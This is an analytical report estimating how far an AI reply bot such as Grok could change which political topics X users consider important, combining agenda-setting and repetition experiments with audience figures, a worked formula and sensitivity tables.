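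This agrees with a finding from the Yale experiments, in which politically knowledgeable viewers were more likely to argue with the news and so changed their priorities less. The finding suggests that a reply bot would have its largest effect on people who don't usually read political threads. Regular participants probably see more of Grok's replies, but they may be the hardest to influence.

*Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience in a News Portal* (Santia, Pingree and colleagues, 2022) reports a 12-day experiment on an online news portal that the researchers built and filled with real, current stories. They varied how many stories participants saw about three topics and, for two other topics, changed the rankings in a sidebar of trending or recommended stories. Both the number of stories and the sidebar rankings affected which topics participants considered important, whatever party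 they supported.

The sidebar is the closer parallel to a Grok answer about what people on X are discussing. When it gave prominence to stories about racism against Black people, participants, especially Republicans, also rated immigration as more important, even though the sidebar had not emphasized immigration. A bot could similarly make a topic it never mentioned seem more important, and a researcher who tracked only the topics the bot added would miss this effect.

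### Why attention might raise importance

None of these experiments used a bot that answers requests, so applying their results to Grok requires an explanation of why attention makes a topic seem important. *Psychology of Agenda-Setting Effects* (McCombs and Stroud, 2014) reviews several ways this can happen, which depend on how closely people follow the media and how relevant the topic is to them. Three explanations lead to different predictions about reply bots.

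The simplest explanation is ease of recall. A topic people have recently encountered comes to mind more easily, and they take that ease as a sign of importance. When a survey asks about the country's problems, the topic is among the first they think of. On this account, it doesn't matter who raised the topic or why. Even a neutral mention has some effect, and knowing that a user called the bot should not weaken it. The effect should also be larger for topics the reader did not already have in mind, and so larger for topics the bot added than for those the user raised.

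The Yale experiments provide weak evidence against the explanation that coverage makes a topic seem more important by making it come to mind more easily. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to describe the stories they remembered. Those who remembered more did not change their priorities more, and the correlations were slightly negative. However, someone can have pollution on their mind without being able to describe any story about it, so memory for stories is a poor measure of how easily the topic comes to mind. The researchers thought the effect on politically inexperienced viewers might be largely automatic.

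Another explanation is that people reason from the content. For example, they learn that factories are dumping toxic waste and conclude that pollution is a serious problem. Iyengar and colleagues found some support for this. The more objections viewers raised to the stories, the less their priorities changed, with a correlation of −0.40 across the 1981 groups. One viewer called a story about toxic waste "overdone" because the reporter had no evidence linking the waste to lung disease. If reasoning were the whole explanation, a neutral mention of a topic would have almost no effect. The increase in importance would come from the facts and arguments in a reply, so it would count as an effect of the reply's wording rather than as a topic effect.

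People may also rely on agenda cues, taking heavy coverage of a problem as proof that it is important without considering why it might be. In *Differentiating cueing from reasoning in agenda-setting effects*, Pingree and Stoycheff (2013) separated this from reasoning by having participants read a summary of recent coverage instead of news stories. The researchers could tell participants that a problem had been in the news a lot, with or without giving reasons to worry about it.

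The effect of a cue without reasons depended on what the researchers call gatekeeping trust, the belief that the media choose stories according to how important the problems are. Such cues had more influence on people with high gatekeeping trust, because they relied on the media's judgement. People with low trust responded more when the cue came with reasons.

*Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (Stoycheff, Pingree and colleagues, 2018) extended this to Twitter. In two experiments, the researchers told people that either the news or Twitter users had paid attention to a problem. News cues had a significant effect on five of the six issues, and Twitter cues on four. For gun policy, both kinds of cue had effects as large as the strongest in *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder's book of newscast experiments. If that result is reliable, being told that others are paying attention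 to a topic can change how important it seems as much as watching days of news about it.

### What readers can infer from a bot's reply

The agenda-cue explanation is the only one in which it matters whether people know how a reply bot works. A front page reflects an editor's judgement about what deserves attention. When Grok writes about immigration because a user asked about it, the reply shows only that one person was curious. Grok did not choose the subject, so readers have no reason to trust it as a gatekeeper. Its reply should therefore be a very weak cue that immigration is important, even for readers who trust Grok's facts.

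An added topic is harder to interpret. If a user asks why rents have gone up and Grok mentions immigration, readers may conclude that the model, or the sources it searched, treated immigration as relevant. But a topic can be relevant to rents without being important to the country. Readers could also attribute the mention to a glitch or to Musk's politics, and might then discount it. Pingree and Stoycheff's results suggest that these sceptical readers would respond more if the reply gave reasons, which would again be an effect of the reply's wording.

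A reply that describes other people's attention, such as "immigration is one of the most discussed topics on X today," is a direct agenda cue. For the cue to work, the reader only needs to believe that Grok counted correctly, not that it chose the topic. Stoycheff and colleagues' Twitter experiments are the best guide to such replies, and they suggest that each exposure has a much larger effect than a plain mention does.

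A cue of this kind isn't necessarily weaker when it is automated. In a later experiment on a news aggregator, labels that presented the feed as an algorithm's selection of "top stories" from mainstream media affected perceived importance more than labels that credited the choice to other users. But the algorithm labels also drew on the reputation of established news outlets, so we can't tell whether people were responding to the algorithm or to the outlets.

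Users' prompts to the bot can also act as cues. When fifty people tag Grok under the same video, anyone scrolling through the thread can see that many others want to know about it. The bot makes this interest visible by giving people a reason to post their questions. But because the users chose the topic and the cue would be the same whatever the bot answered, the cue is an effect of having a bot on the platform, not of the topics the bot adds.

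The explanations can all be partly right, because a single reply can bring a topic to mind, give reasons to worry about it and report that others are worried. For a plain, neutral mention, ease of recall predicts a small effect, while reasoning and cues predict almost none. This is a reason to choose a value well below what the news experiments suggest.

### The Google Assistant survey

*Hey Google, What is in the News?*, the week-long Dutch survey from October 2021, is the closest study of a conversational system. It compared 112 people who mainly got their news from Google Assistant with 126 who used Facebook and 114 who used the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Each day, the researchers checked whether the issues a person listed were among the five most common answers.

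Facebook and NOS users agreed about equally, and Google Assistant users agreed least. The researchers had expected NOS readers to agree most, because they all see much the same website, and Facebook users to agree least, because each has a different feed, with Google Assistant users in between. Most of their predictions that trust and attention would strengthen each channel's influence also failed. They advise caution about the differences between channels because the confidence intervals overlapped.

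The survey does not estimate an effect per exposure. It did not match participants' answers with the news the assistant gave them, so it cannot show that any topic became more important to them after the assistant mentioned it. Participants also chose their own channels and may have followed other news during the week.

A conversational system that gives different people different topics can change many individuals' priorities without making any one topic more prominent nationally, which complicates any estimate of its effect. Suppose Grok leads a thousand people to think more about immigration, another thousand to think more about pensions, and so on through fifty topics. A national survey would find almost no change in the ranking of topics, although 50,000 people's priorities had changed. Only researchers who knew which topics each person had seen could detect the effect.

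The Dutch participants used a voice assistant that predated the spread of large language models, and they heard its answers in private. Renault and colleagues' experiment with AI fact-checks is closer to Grok in both text and setting, but they measured beliefs rather than the perceived importance of topics. The newscast experiments remain the most usable source for estimating the size of the effect.

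### Choosing an effect per exposure

An added topic typically takes up one sentence of a reply. A sentence of about 20 words takes about eight seconds to say aloud, while the stories in the Yale experiments averaged about three minutes. We can scale the stories' effect down to a single sentence in two ways.

If perceived importance rises in proportion to exposure time, eight seconds of exposure to a topic would raise it by 0.08 points for defence in 1980, 0.06 for defence in 1981, 0.11 for pollution and 0.01 for inflation. The average is about 0.06 points on the 100-point scale. If one sentence has the same effect as a whole story, the average is about 1.7 points. Ease of recall gives some reason to expect a value above 0.06, because a topic can come to mind within a second and further minutes may add little. But 1.7 is surely too high for a plain mention, since a passing remark would then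 have the same effect as a three-minute report on Soviet military superiority.

Other considerations favour a value near the lower end. The newscast stories were alarming, participants had come to watch them, and experiments that small tend to overestimate effects. Gauthier and colleagues' feed experiment provides a rough check. Ranking replaced at least 15 of every hundred posts for about seven weeks and moved priorities by 4.7 points. Someone who scrolled through a hundred posts a day would have seen more than 700 replacement posts, for an average effect of less than 0.01 points each. Most of those posts would have been unrelated to the issues in the survey. If one in ten was relevant, each relevant post would account for about 0.06 points. The agreement with the newscast figure is partly luck, but the check makes a value of several points per mention hard to defend.

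Stoycheff and colleagues' results justify higher values for explicit agenda cues. The largest effects in the Yale newscasts of 1980 and 1981 were around 10 points, so a cue effect that rivals them could be that large. But 10 points would be a poor choice for the typical value, because only one issue reached that level and Twitter cues had no significant effect on two of the six. Readers also have much less reason to dwell on a cue in a busy thread than on one in an experiment.

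| Kind of mention | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mention of a topic | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Statement that many others are discussing it | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The values are in points on a 100-point importance scale and apply to one person who reads the mention once and answers a survey within about a day. They are judgements based on the experiments, not measurements. The low value is better for a topic that most people already consider urgent, as Americans did inflation in 1981. The high values may suit people who rarely follow politics.

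These points are not percentages of people. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone's rating rose by 0.1 points, or that one reader in a hundred raised theirs by 10 points and the rest didn't change. Only large changes like the second are likely to affect which problem someone names as the most important. If each point meant one more person in a hundred naming the topic, a rise of 0.1 would mean one more in a thousand, but the newscast experiments give no basis for choosing this or any other rate.

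The values also apply only to people who have read the sentence, and a view can be counted without the person reading it. An estimate based on views therefore has to multiply the effect by the share of views in which someone reads as far as the added topic. If that share is one in five, the central value for a plain mention falls from 0.1 points per reader to 0.02 points per view.

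## What repeated exposure adds

The working value of 0.1 points for a plain mention applies to someone who reads about a topic once. A reply bot can bring up the same topic in many threads, and the tenth mention may have a larger or smaller effect than the first. Experiments in which one account keeps mentioning a topic have mostly measured outcomes other than importance. Psychologists have studied whether repetition makes people like something, believe it, think that others agree with it or find it serious. A reader can become surer that giraffes are pregnant for 425 days without thinking that giraffes matter more. The research is still useful for estimating how much each further encounter adds.

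### The first encounter usually adds the most

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc presented evidence for the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply by encountering them. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* reports that the evidence came from words, music and contact between people, and that liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves of liking against exposure and found that liking rises, peaks and then falls. The peak came at about 62 exposures, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021).

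Liking is a poor stand-in for importance, since people often consider a problem important because they dislike it. Perceived truth is somewhat closer, and it also rises with repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered this illusory truth effect in 1977. They had people judge plausible statements in three sessions and repeated half of the statements in the later two. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer each time, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, which resembles the ease-of-recall explanation of agenda-setting.

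Most later experiments used three repetitions or fewer, but Hassan and Barber used up to 27. In their second experiment, 57 American adults under 36 read trivia statements and said how interesting each one was. A week later, they rated the same statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
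| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

A single exposure produced half of the total increase, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber call the relationship logarithmic because the logarithm of one plus the number of exposures fitted the ratings better than a straight line did. But the averages level off sooner than that curve, on which one exposure would have only 21% of the effect of 27.

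The size of the effect generalizes from trivia to news less well than its shape does. In the first of three experiments in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) showed 262 people real news headlines three times and had them rate the headlines' truth immediately afterwards. Ratings rose by 0.20 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.75 points for trivia that Hassan and Barber's participants had seen three times. The increase was about the same, 0.17 points, when the headlines reported the same event in different words each time, so a bot can repeat an idea effectively without reusing the same wording.

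### One account can sound like many people

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widespread. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students statements in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Students who read one statement estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. The estimate was 66% after three statements from the same person and 72% after one statement each from three people.

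Weaver and colleagues report that one person repeating an opinion three times was, on average, 90% as influential as three people. That figure seems to compare the final estimates (66 is about 90% of 72) rather than the increases. In the homeowner experiment, the repetitive speaker raised the estimate by 9 points and the two extra speakers raised it by 15, so repetition had about 60% of the effect of extra speakers.

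Readers might reasonably guess that someone who keeps repeating a view knows others share it. To rule out this explanation, the team showed 305 students an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some also saw two identical copies below it, as if the e-mail software had duplicated the text. The copies raised students' estimates of support within the party from 38% to 44%, even among those who knew they had read one message three times.

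Pillai and Fazio found that repetition from several sources had no more effect than repetition from one. In their third experiment, 227 people saw headlines next to photographs of the people who had supposedly shared them. Participants estimated that 56.2% of social media users would believe a new headline. For headlines they had seen three times, the estimate was 60.0% if one person had shared them and 59.9% if three people had. Participants also remembered the sources poorly. When asked how many people had shared a headline that one person had shared three times, they guessed 1.84 on average. Sutton (2025), in *Illusory Consensus Effect*, summarizes a related finding by Jalbert and Pillai that repeating a piece of information makes people think it is more widely known.

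Someone who reads about immigration in ten Grok answers may likewise feel that everyone on X is talking about it. That impression is partly correct if ten users asked about immigration, but if Grok added the topic each time, the reader has mistaken one system's output for public concern. This would change what people think others care about, and they could take that as a cue for which issues are important.

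Prior knowledge gives some protection against the effect of repetition. Weaver and colleagues repeated the party experiment with 110 students, attributing a moderate view on abortion either to a member of the Belgian party or to a Republican. Estimated support in the unfamiliar party rose from 43% with one statement to 63% with three. For the Republicans, whose position the students already knew, the estimate did not change significantly (43% with one statement and 39% with three). It should therefore be easier for a bot to exaggerate concern about an obscure topic than about one with familiar poll numbers.

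### Wrongdoing, risk and importance

Repetition can also make a problem seem less serious. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged a wrongdoing less severely after reading the same description of it repeatedly. The effect is small. In one experiment of this kind, with about a thousand people, average ratings of how unethical the acts were fell by about 2 points from near 70. A bot that mentioned the same corruption case in many threads could keep corruption on people's minds while weakening the outrage that makes them call it a pressing problem. But these participants judged individual acts, and someone could find each new case less shocking and still conclude that corruption matters more because it seems so common.

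In an experiment with a simulated microblog, readers' perception of a risk rose and then fell as the number of reports about it increased. Lu, Xie and Liu (2015), in *Inverted U-shaped model*, had 138 students at Peking University read 60 short posts, some of which reported illegal additives in an energy drink. The students then rated how likely the drink was to harm them, how serious the harm would be and how worried they were. The average rating on a 100-point scale was 55 after 3 reports, between 67 and 69 after 9, 15 or 21, and 52 after 30.

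Worry about a hazard is close to perceived importance, and the setting is more like X than a list of trivia is. But the reports were alarming, so the results combine the effect of attention to the topic with the effect of the content. No group read fewer than two reports, so the experiment can't show how much effect the first one had. The fall appeared only when half of all posts were about the same drink, so it is unlikely to matter for Grok.

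Weaver and colleagues did ask about importance in one experiment with 196 students. Students who read three statements by the same homeowner rated open space as more important to New Jersey homeowners than students who read only one statement (5.02 versus 4.64 on a seven-point scale). That is about 6 points on a 100-point scale for two further statements, far more than the working value for a plain mention. But the statements argued for open space, and the students were rating its importance to other people. The difference also disappeared after the researchers adjusted for students' estimates of how many homeowners agreed. They suggest that the students inferred importance from support, although a single survey can't establish which judgement came first.

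The agenda-setting experiments measured people's own priorities, but they provide little evidence about how the effect changes with each additional story. Iyengar and colleagues had no group that saw only one extra story. The portal experiment by Santia and colleagues found that the number of stories mattered, which at least suggests that stories after the first also have an effect.

*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make statements seem truer or more fake, depending on what people are asked to judge. It is therefore reasonable to assume, but not certain, that each further exposure adds less to a topic's perceived importance.

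### Many people once or fewer people many times

If gains diminish, the same number of views has a larger total effect when more people share them. Suppose a topic gets a million views, everyone reads what they see, and the response to n readings is ln(1 + n), where ln is the natural logarithm. If a million people read one mention each, the total is

1,000,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693,000 units

If 100,000 people read ten mentions each, it is

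100,000 × ln 11 ≈ 240,000 units

Spreading the views has almost three times the effect. Other assumptions change this ratio or reverse it. Units differ between table rows, so only the two totals within a row are comparable.

| Response to repeated mentions | A million people, one mention each | 100,000 people, ten mentions each |
|---|---|---|
| Every mention adds the same amount | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
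| Logarithmic | 693,000 | 240,000 |
| As in Hassan and Barber's truth ratings | 620,000 | about 114,000 |
| No effect before the fifth mention, then one unit | 0 | 100,000 |
| Logarithmic, after 200 earlier encounters elsewhere | 4,960 | 4,860 |

The third row uses the increases Hassan and Barber measured after one exposure and after nine, the closest number to ten they tested. With those figures, spreading the views has more than five times the effect of concentrating them.

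The fourth row shows a threshold response, in which people ignore a topic until they have seen it several times, so spreading the views across more people achieves nothing. A survey that asks for the single most important problem need not produce this response overall, even though a topic has to overtake each person's current answer before it counts. People differ in how close the topic already is to the top of their list. If these gaps vary smoothly across the population, even a small rise in importance moves the topic to the top for a few people, and the total number who name it behaves much like its average rating. Concentrating the views on fewer people works better only if almost everyone needs several mentions before anything changes.

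The last row is probably the most realistic for a prominent topic such as immigration. Someone who has already met it 200 times in the news gains about 1/140 as much from the next mention as someone who has never met it. Ten more mentions then have almost exactly ten times the effect of one, so the distribution of views hardly matters. For an obscure topic, each early mention does far more, and reaching many people once has a clear advantage. (A researcher who measured the effect with an obscure topic and applied it to immigration would overestimate it badly.)

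### How often one person meets the same topic

In the sample from Bobek and colleagues, 76.8% of users called Grok only once and 1.46% called it at least five times. The most active 1% of users accounted for 8.56% of activity. These figures cover a sample of exchanges, not each user's full history, so they can make repeated use look rarer than it is. If the sample contained one in every fifty exchanges, chosen at random, 91% of the sampled users who had really called Grok ten times would appear exactly once. The true share of one-time users is probably well below 76.8%.

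A person who has never tagged Grok can read its answers in dozens of threads, and people who tag it often may ask about a different subject each time. Measuring repeated exposure requires counting how many times one person reads about the same added topic, and only X could do that directly.

Thirty million views a day among 125 million users is roughly seven views per user a month. If people read as far as the added topic in one view out of five, and Grok adds immigration to 3% of its replies, the average user reads one of these mentions about every two years. Someone who sees ten Grok answers a day would read about two a month. So for most people and most topics, the effect of a second mention from the bot hardly matters.

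Repetition matters more when the bot keeps returning to one subject. If a faulty instruction put the same topic into half of all replies, the person who sees ten replies a day would read about thirty mentions in a month. Those thirty mentions would have about five times the effect of one if the response is logarithmic, but only about twice the effect if importance behaves like Hassan and Barber's truth ratings.

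### How fast the effects fade

*The trajectory of truth* tested 567 people immediately after they had read a set of statements, then after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones after a month, but the difference shrank as the delay grew.

In Communication Currents, researchers describe an experiment in which some people saw the same news article repeatedly over two weeks and others saw it only once. Repetition strengthened the effect of a negative article on opinions, but not the effect of a positive one. It also made the effects last longer, and they were still detectable four weeks after the last article. If the same is true of which topics seem important, a bot that keeps raising a subject in alarming terms would influence people for longer than one that mentions it neutrally.

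The effect of repetition on impressions of what others think can grow after a short delay. Weaver and colleagues had Princeton students read posts in favour of opening professional schools, an idea the students knew was unpopular on campus. Immediately afterwards, three posts by one student raised estimates of campus support no more than a single post did. Among students who spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article before giving their estimate, it was 4.37 on a seven-point scale after three posts and 3.55 after one. The team attributes this to the opinion still feeling familiar when the students had begun to forget why. A survey directly below a Grok reply could therefore miss some of the reply's influence on what readers think others care about.

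Fading limits how far small effects build up. Suppose each mention raises a topic's importance by 0.1 points and the increase halves every week. Someone who reads one mention a week will never be more than 0.2 points above their starting level, because each week's loss eventually cancels the gain. Without fading, a year of weekly mentions would add up to 5.2 points. If the increase took a month to halve, the limit would be about 0.7 points. No experiment has measured how quickly the effect of a bot's mentions fades. Unless fading is very slow, an estimate should count the mentions people have read in recent weeks, not every mention since the bot's launch.

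## Putting the numbers together: a worked estimate

To estimate how far a bot shifts a topic's importance, a researcher can work out how often the average person sees the added topic and multiply by the effect of seeing it once. In full:

average shift = added topic share × replies per day × mean views per reply ÷ audience × effect per exposure × persistence

| Term | Meaning | Unit | Starting value |
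|---|---|---|---|
| Added topic share | The topic's share of replies minus its share of prompt posts | fraction | 0.01 |
| Replies per day | The bot's public answers | replies per day | 204,000 |
| Mean views | Average displays of one reply | views per reply | 147 |
| Audience | Everyone whose average the estimate describes | people | 50 million |
| Effect per exposure | Rise in the chance that a person names the topic as important | percentage points per view | 1 |
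| Persistence | Days' worth of views that still have an effect at the time of the survey | days | 30 |

Only the replies and views are measurements, and they cover English replies in autumn 2025. The rest are assumptions.

If nothing fades within a month, a survey on the last day measures the effect of all 30 days, so persistence is 30. If the effect halves every week, the early days add little by the time of the survey, and persistence is only 9.6. For a half-life of h days and a period of T days, persistence is h ÷ ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

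Multiplying averages assumes that replies that add the topic get as many views, on average, as other replies. If Grok brings in immigration mostly in busy political threads, the estimate will be too low.

### An ordinary month

Suppose the share of Grok's replies that mention immigration rises by one percentage point. Grok's replies get about 30 million views a day, so the increase adds about 300,000 daily views of replies that mention immigration, or 9 million over 30 days. Spread across 50 million people, that is an average of 0.18 extra exposures per person. If each exposure raises a person's chance of naming immigration as important by one percentage point, the average increase is 0.18 percentage points.

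If the effect is one point, 0.18 is a maximum, because the calculation assumes that people read everything they see, that the effect doesn't fade, and that a repeated mention works as well as a new one. One point is also a high estimate for a passing mention, since the feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues implied only about 0.06 points per relevant post.

### X's audience in 2026

The assumed 50 million is far below the published counts. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the share prospectus of the company that now owns X, gives about 550 million monthly users at the end of March 2026. This figure covers everyone with a registered account who used X or Grok at least once in 30 days, though press reports have treated it as X's alone. About 117 million of these users used Grok's AI features. Even if none of those people had opened X, X would still have had about 433 million users.

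Similarweb's estimates are much lower. Social Media Today (2026) cites 302 million monthly mobile users in June 2026 and 123.7 million daily mobile users. *X's Advertising Business Continues to Tank* (2026) dates the daily figure to July. Both counts leave out people who use X only in a web browser. Social Media Today estimates that about 85% of X's users are on mobile, so including the rest would bring the monthly count to around 355 million. That still leaves a large gap, and nobody outside the company can say which count is more accurate.

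| Audience | People | Exposures per person in 30 days | Shift at 1 point per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 50 million | 0.18 | 0.18 points |
| Daily mobile users, July 2026 | 123.7 million | 0.073 | 0.073 points |
| Monthly mobile users, June 2026 | 302 million | 0.030 | 0.030 points |
| Monthly users of X or Grok, March 2026 | 550 million | 0.016 | 0.016 points |

The better figure is 0.030 points, which uses the monthly count, because the survey covers everyone who used X in the past month. The daily count applies to someone who opens X every day and sees as much as that day's average user, which would mean seeing the topic 0.073 times in a month.

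The table divides views of English replies by the number of users worldwide, which understates the effect on people who read English. Including replies in all languages raises the result for 302 million users from 0.030 to 0.046 points, if the other replies also average 147 views.

### A fault that lasts a day

Suppose a bad instruction puts a topic no user had asked about into half of all replies for a day. Half of the 30 million views is 15 million. With the assumed audience of 50 million, each person sees the topic 0.3 times on average. At one point per exposure, the shift is 0.3 points. Persistence here is one day because the survey takes place as soon as the fault ends.

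For a one-day estimate, the daily user count is the natural audience size. Dividing the views by that count gives 0.12 exposures per user and an estimated effect of 0.12 points. Dividing the same views by the 302 million monthly users lowers the effect to 0.05 points.

One day of the fault produces as many views of the topic as 50 days of the ordinary addition. How the two compare later depends on how quickly the effect fades. If it halves every week, the effect of a steady addition levels off at about ten days' worth of views. The fault's effect starts out five times as large and falls below that level after about 16 days.

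The average of 147 views may be too low during a fault, and screenshots of strange answers could reach many people not counted in the 15 million.

### When the average hides the effect

An average rise of 0.03 points can result from a much larger rise in a small group. Suppose that all 9 million views in the ordinary month go to 3 million people who spend hours in political threads, about 1% of monthly mobile users. Each sees the topic three times. If each exposure adds one point, the share of this group naming immigration rises by 3 points, and the average across all users is still 0.03. With a logarithmic response, three exposures have twice the effect of one, so the group's rise is 2 points.

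A survey of 1,000 X users would include about ten of these heavy readers, far too few to detect a change of 2 or 3 points, so researchers would have to look for them deliberately.

Some small groups also matter out of proportion to their size. Axios describes AI professionals as a tiny but valuable part of X's user base. Its example is TBPN, a live technology show on X that OpenAI bought for a rumoured "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. If Grok kept raising one policy question in the threads these people read, it could reach employees and investors who make decisions about that policy.

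Journalists can pass a topic on to people who never saw the reply. Suppose 5,000 journalists see a topic that Grok has added, one in a thousand writes an article because of it, and each of the five articles has 100,000 readers. In the Yale newscast experiments, each story raised viewers' ratings of its topic's importance by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, the articles would add 500,000 × 1.7 = 850,000 points, summed over all readers.

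The direct route, in which people read the replies themselves, produces fewer points than the articles. If people read the added topic in one view out of five, 9 million views give 1.8 million readings. At the working value of 0.1 points for a plain mention, that comes to 180,000 points, about a fifth of the total from the articles. But if one journalist in ten thousand writes an article, the articles produce about half as many points as the replies. The numbers of journalists, articles and readers are invented, and no one has measured the real rate at which journalists write such articles. A formula based only on views of replies leaves out the effect of the articles.

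### Which inputs matter most

The round figure of one percentage point per view is fifty times the working value of 0.02 points per view for a plain mention. Using the working value in the formula also requires assuming, without evidence, that each one-point rise on the importance scale corresponds to one more person in a hundred naming the topic.

With an effect of 0.02 points per view, 302 million users and a half-life of one week, the ordinary month's shift falls from 0.18 points to about 0.0002. The larger audience reduces it by a factor of 6, fading by a factor of 3, and the weaker effect by a factor of 50. About 1.9 more people per million would then name immigration, or nearly 600 of X's monthly mobile users.

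The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their working values.

| Input | Low estimate | Working value | High estimate | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per reader | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.2 to 19 |
| Added topic share | 0.2 points | 1 point | 5 points | 0.4 to 9.5 |
| Persistence | 2.9 days | 9.6 days | 30 days | 0.6 to 6.0 |
| Views per day | 6 million | 30 million | 46 million | 0.4 to 2.9 |
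| Audience | 550 million | 302 million | 123.7 million | 1.0 to 4.7 |
| Share of views in which the person reads the topic | 10% | 20% | 40% | 1.0 to 3.8 |

Doubling any input except the audience doubles the result, so the inputs differ in influence only because we know some of them better than others. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the inputs vary independently, the effect per reader, which is the least certain input, accounts for nearly half of the result's uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The added topic share accounts for almost a quarter, and the audience for about 5%.

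On the same assumptions, the result has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.04 and 34 people per million. Setting all six inputs to their high estimates gives about 2,200 per million, or 0.22 percentage points, but it is unlikely that all of them are that high.

The range for the added topic share is a guess because nobody has published an estimate for Grok. The range for views reflects two opposing changes since 2025. After the March 2026 paywall, only paying subscribers could call Grok in threads, and Social Media Today (2026) had earlier reported that X had about 4.4 million Premium subscribers. For English replies to continue at the 2025 rate, one subscriber in 22 would have to get an answer every day. That seems high, since many subscribers presumably pay for other features.

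People also seem to be spending more time on X. EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026) reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cites Sensor Tower data. If views of Grok's replies had grown at the same rate and the paywall had changed nothing, they would now be about 42 million a day. The paywall has probably reduced views more than the extra time has increased them, so 30 million is more likely to be too high than too low.

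The estimate also depends heavily on how Grok mentions the topic. If Grok presents immigration as one of the most discussed topics on X, the working effect per reader is ten times higher, and the result for an ordinary month rises to about 19 people per million. For the one-day fault, a plain mention gives about 24 people per million daily users.

### One large account and a few small news outlets

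A single post by a very large account can easily outweigh the bot's ordinary contribution to a topic. The Grok account's marketing video of August 2025 passed 78 million views. At 300,000 views a day, the added mentions of immigration would take 260 days to get as many. The most-viewed root post that Mei and colleagues found had 1.52 billion views, which would take the bot almost 14 years. (That is five views for every monthly mobile user, so the count must include many repeat views or people outside Similarweb's estimate.)

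A root post can also be entirely about its topic, while an added mention may be one sentence that most viewers never reach. But a large account's followers may have already seen many of its posts on the same subject, so another one could have less effect per view than a Grok reply that introduces a topic to people who weren't thinking about it.

The bot looks less insignificant when compared with the root posts that people usually call Grok under. Those posts had a median of 39,304 views, so 300,000 views a day equals the views of between seven and eight median posts.

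The comparison with small news outlets depends on whether researchers count the bot's own replies. The articles in the experiments by King and colleagues led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts in a week. If Grok adds immigration to 1% of its English replies, it writes about 14,300 extra posts on the topic in a week. A researcher who counted all posts would find an increase as large as the one the outlets produced, even if the bot had influenced no one. Studies that use post counts therefore have to exclude the bot's replies.

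To match the outlets in posts written by people, the bot would have to prompt one extra post for every 160 views of the added topic. Grok's replies get about one like for every 188 views, and writing a post about a new subject takes much more effort than liking one. In an ordinary week, the bot would therefore probably prompt fewer of these posts than a few small news outlets would.

During the one-day fault, only one in every 1,140 of the 15 million views would have to prompt a post, which is much easier to believe. But many of those posts would probably be about the bot's strange behaviour, so they would not show that people had come to consider the topic important.

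### Diminishing returns

The estimate treats every exposure as equal, so it is too high if repeated mentions add less and less. The error is small when few people see more than one mention. In the ordinary month, with 0.03 exposures per person spread at random, only about one in seventy of the people who see the added topic sees it again. Assuming a logarithmic response lowers the estimate by less than 1% in that month, by 2 or 3% for the one-day fault, and by a third for the heavy readers who see the topic three times.

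A threshold at the fifth mention would matter more, because the shift would then be zero in the ordinary month, even among the heavy readers. But such a threshold is unlikely for a topic that most people have already come across elsewhere.

Those earlier encounters also reduce the effect of each new mention. The working value already accounts for some of this, because the newscast experiments used problems viewers already knew about, such as defence and pollution. For a topic that dominates the news, using the low estimate per reader would reduce the result for an ordinary month to about 0.2 people per million.

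### Competition between topics

Researchers can't apply the formula to each topic separately and trust all the results. If a survey lets people name only one problem, any increase in the share who name immigration has to reduce the share who give some other answer.

Suppose ten topics start out equally important and Grok adds one point of each to its replies. Each topic gains from its own mentions, but every mention of the other nine takes a little away. The gains and losses cancel, so the ranking doesn't change. If Grok adds one point of immigration and 0.8 points of each of the others, immigration gains only a fifth of what the formula predicts. If Grok adds less of one topic than of the others, that topic would lose importance.

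An estimate for one topic therefore requires the added shares of its main competitors. If Grok adds posts on many topics, competition between them could remove nearly all of the effect. Competition matters much less when a fault makes Grok repeat one subject, because its additions to other topics are small by comparison.

Grok's replies also compete with other posts for readers' time. SpaceX reports about 350 million posts a day on X, including replies and reposts and possibly posts by AI. Grok's replies in all languages come to about 314,000 a day, or about one post in 1,100. Someone who reads a Grok answer might otherwise have read another reply in the same thread. If that reply would also have mentioned immigration, Grok's answer didn't increase the number of mentions the person saw, and the estimate is too high.

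### Feedback from ranking

Ranking can make the estimate too low. If a mention of immigration gets people to reply, X may show the thread to more people and may also show more posts on the subject to those who replied. If each exposure leads to r further exposures on average, each of those leads to r more, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original number. An r of 0.1 raises the estimate by 11%, an r of 0.5 doubles it, and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

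For ordinary replies, r is probably near the bottom of this range, because few people respond to them and almost nobody reposts them. It could be negative if an answer ends a discussion that would otherwise have continued. The average of 147 views already reflects ranking's effect on the replies' own views in the first 48 hours, so the formula misses only the extra views of other posts. A widely shared answer could have a much higher r.

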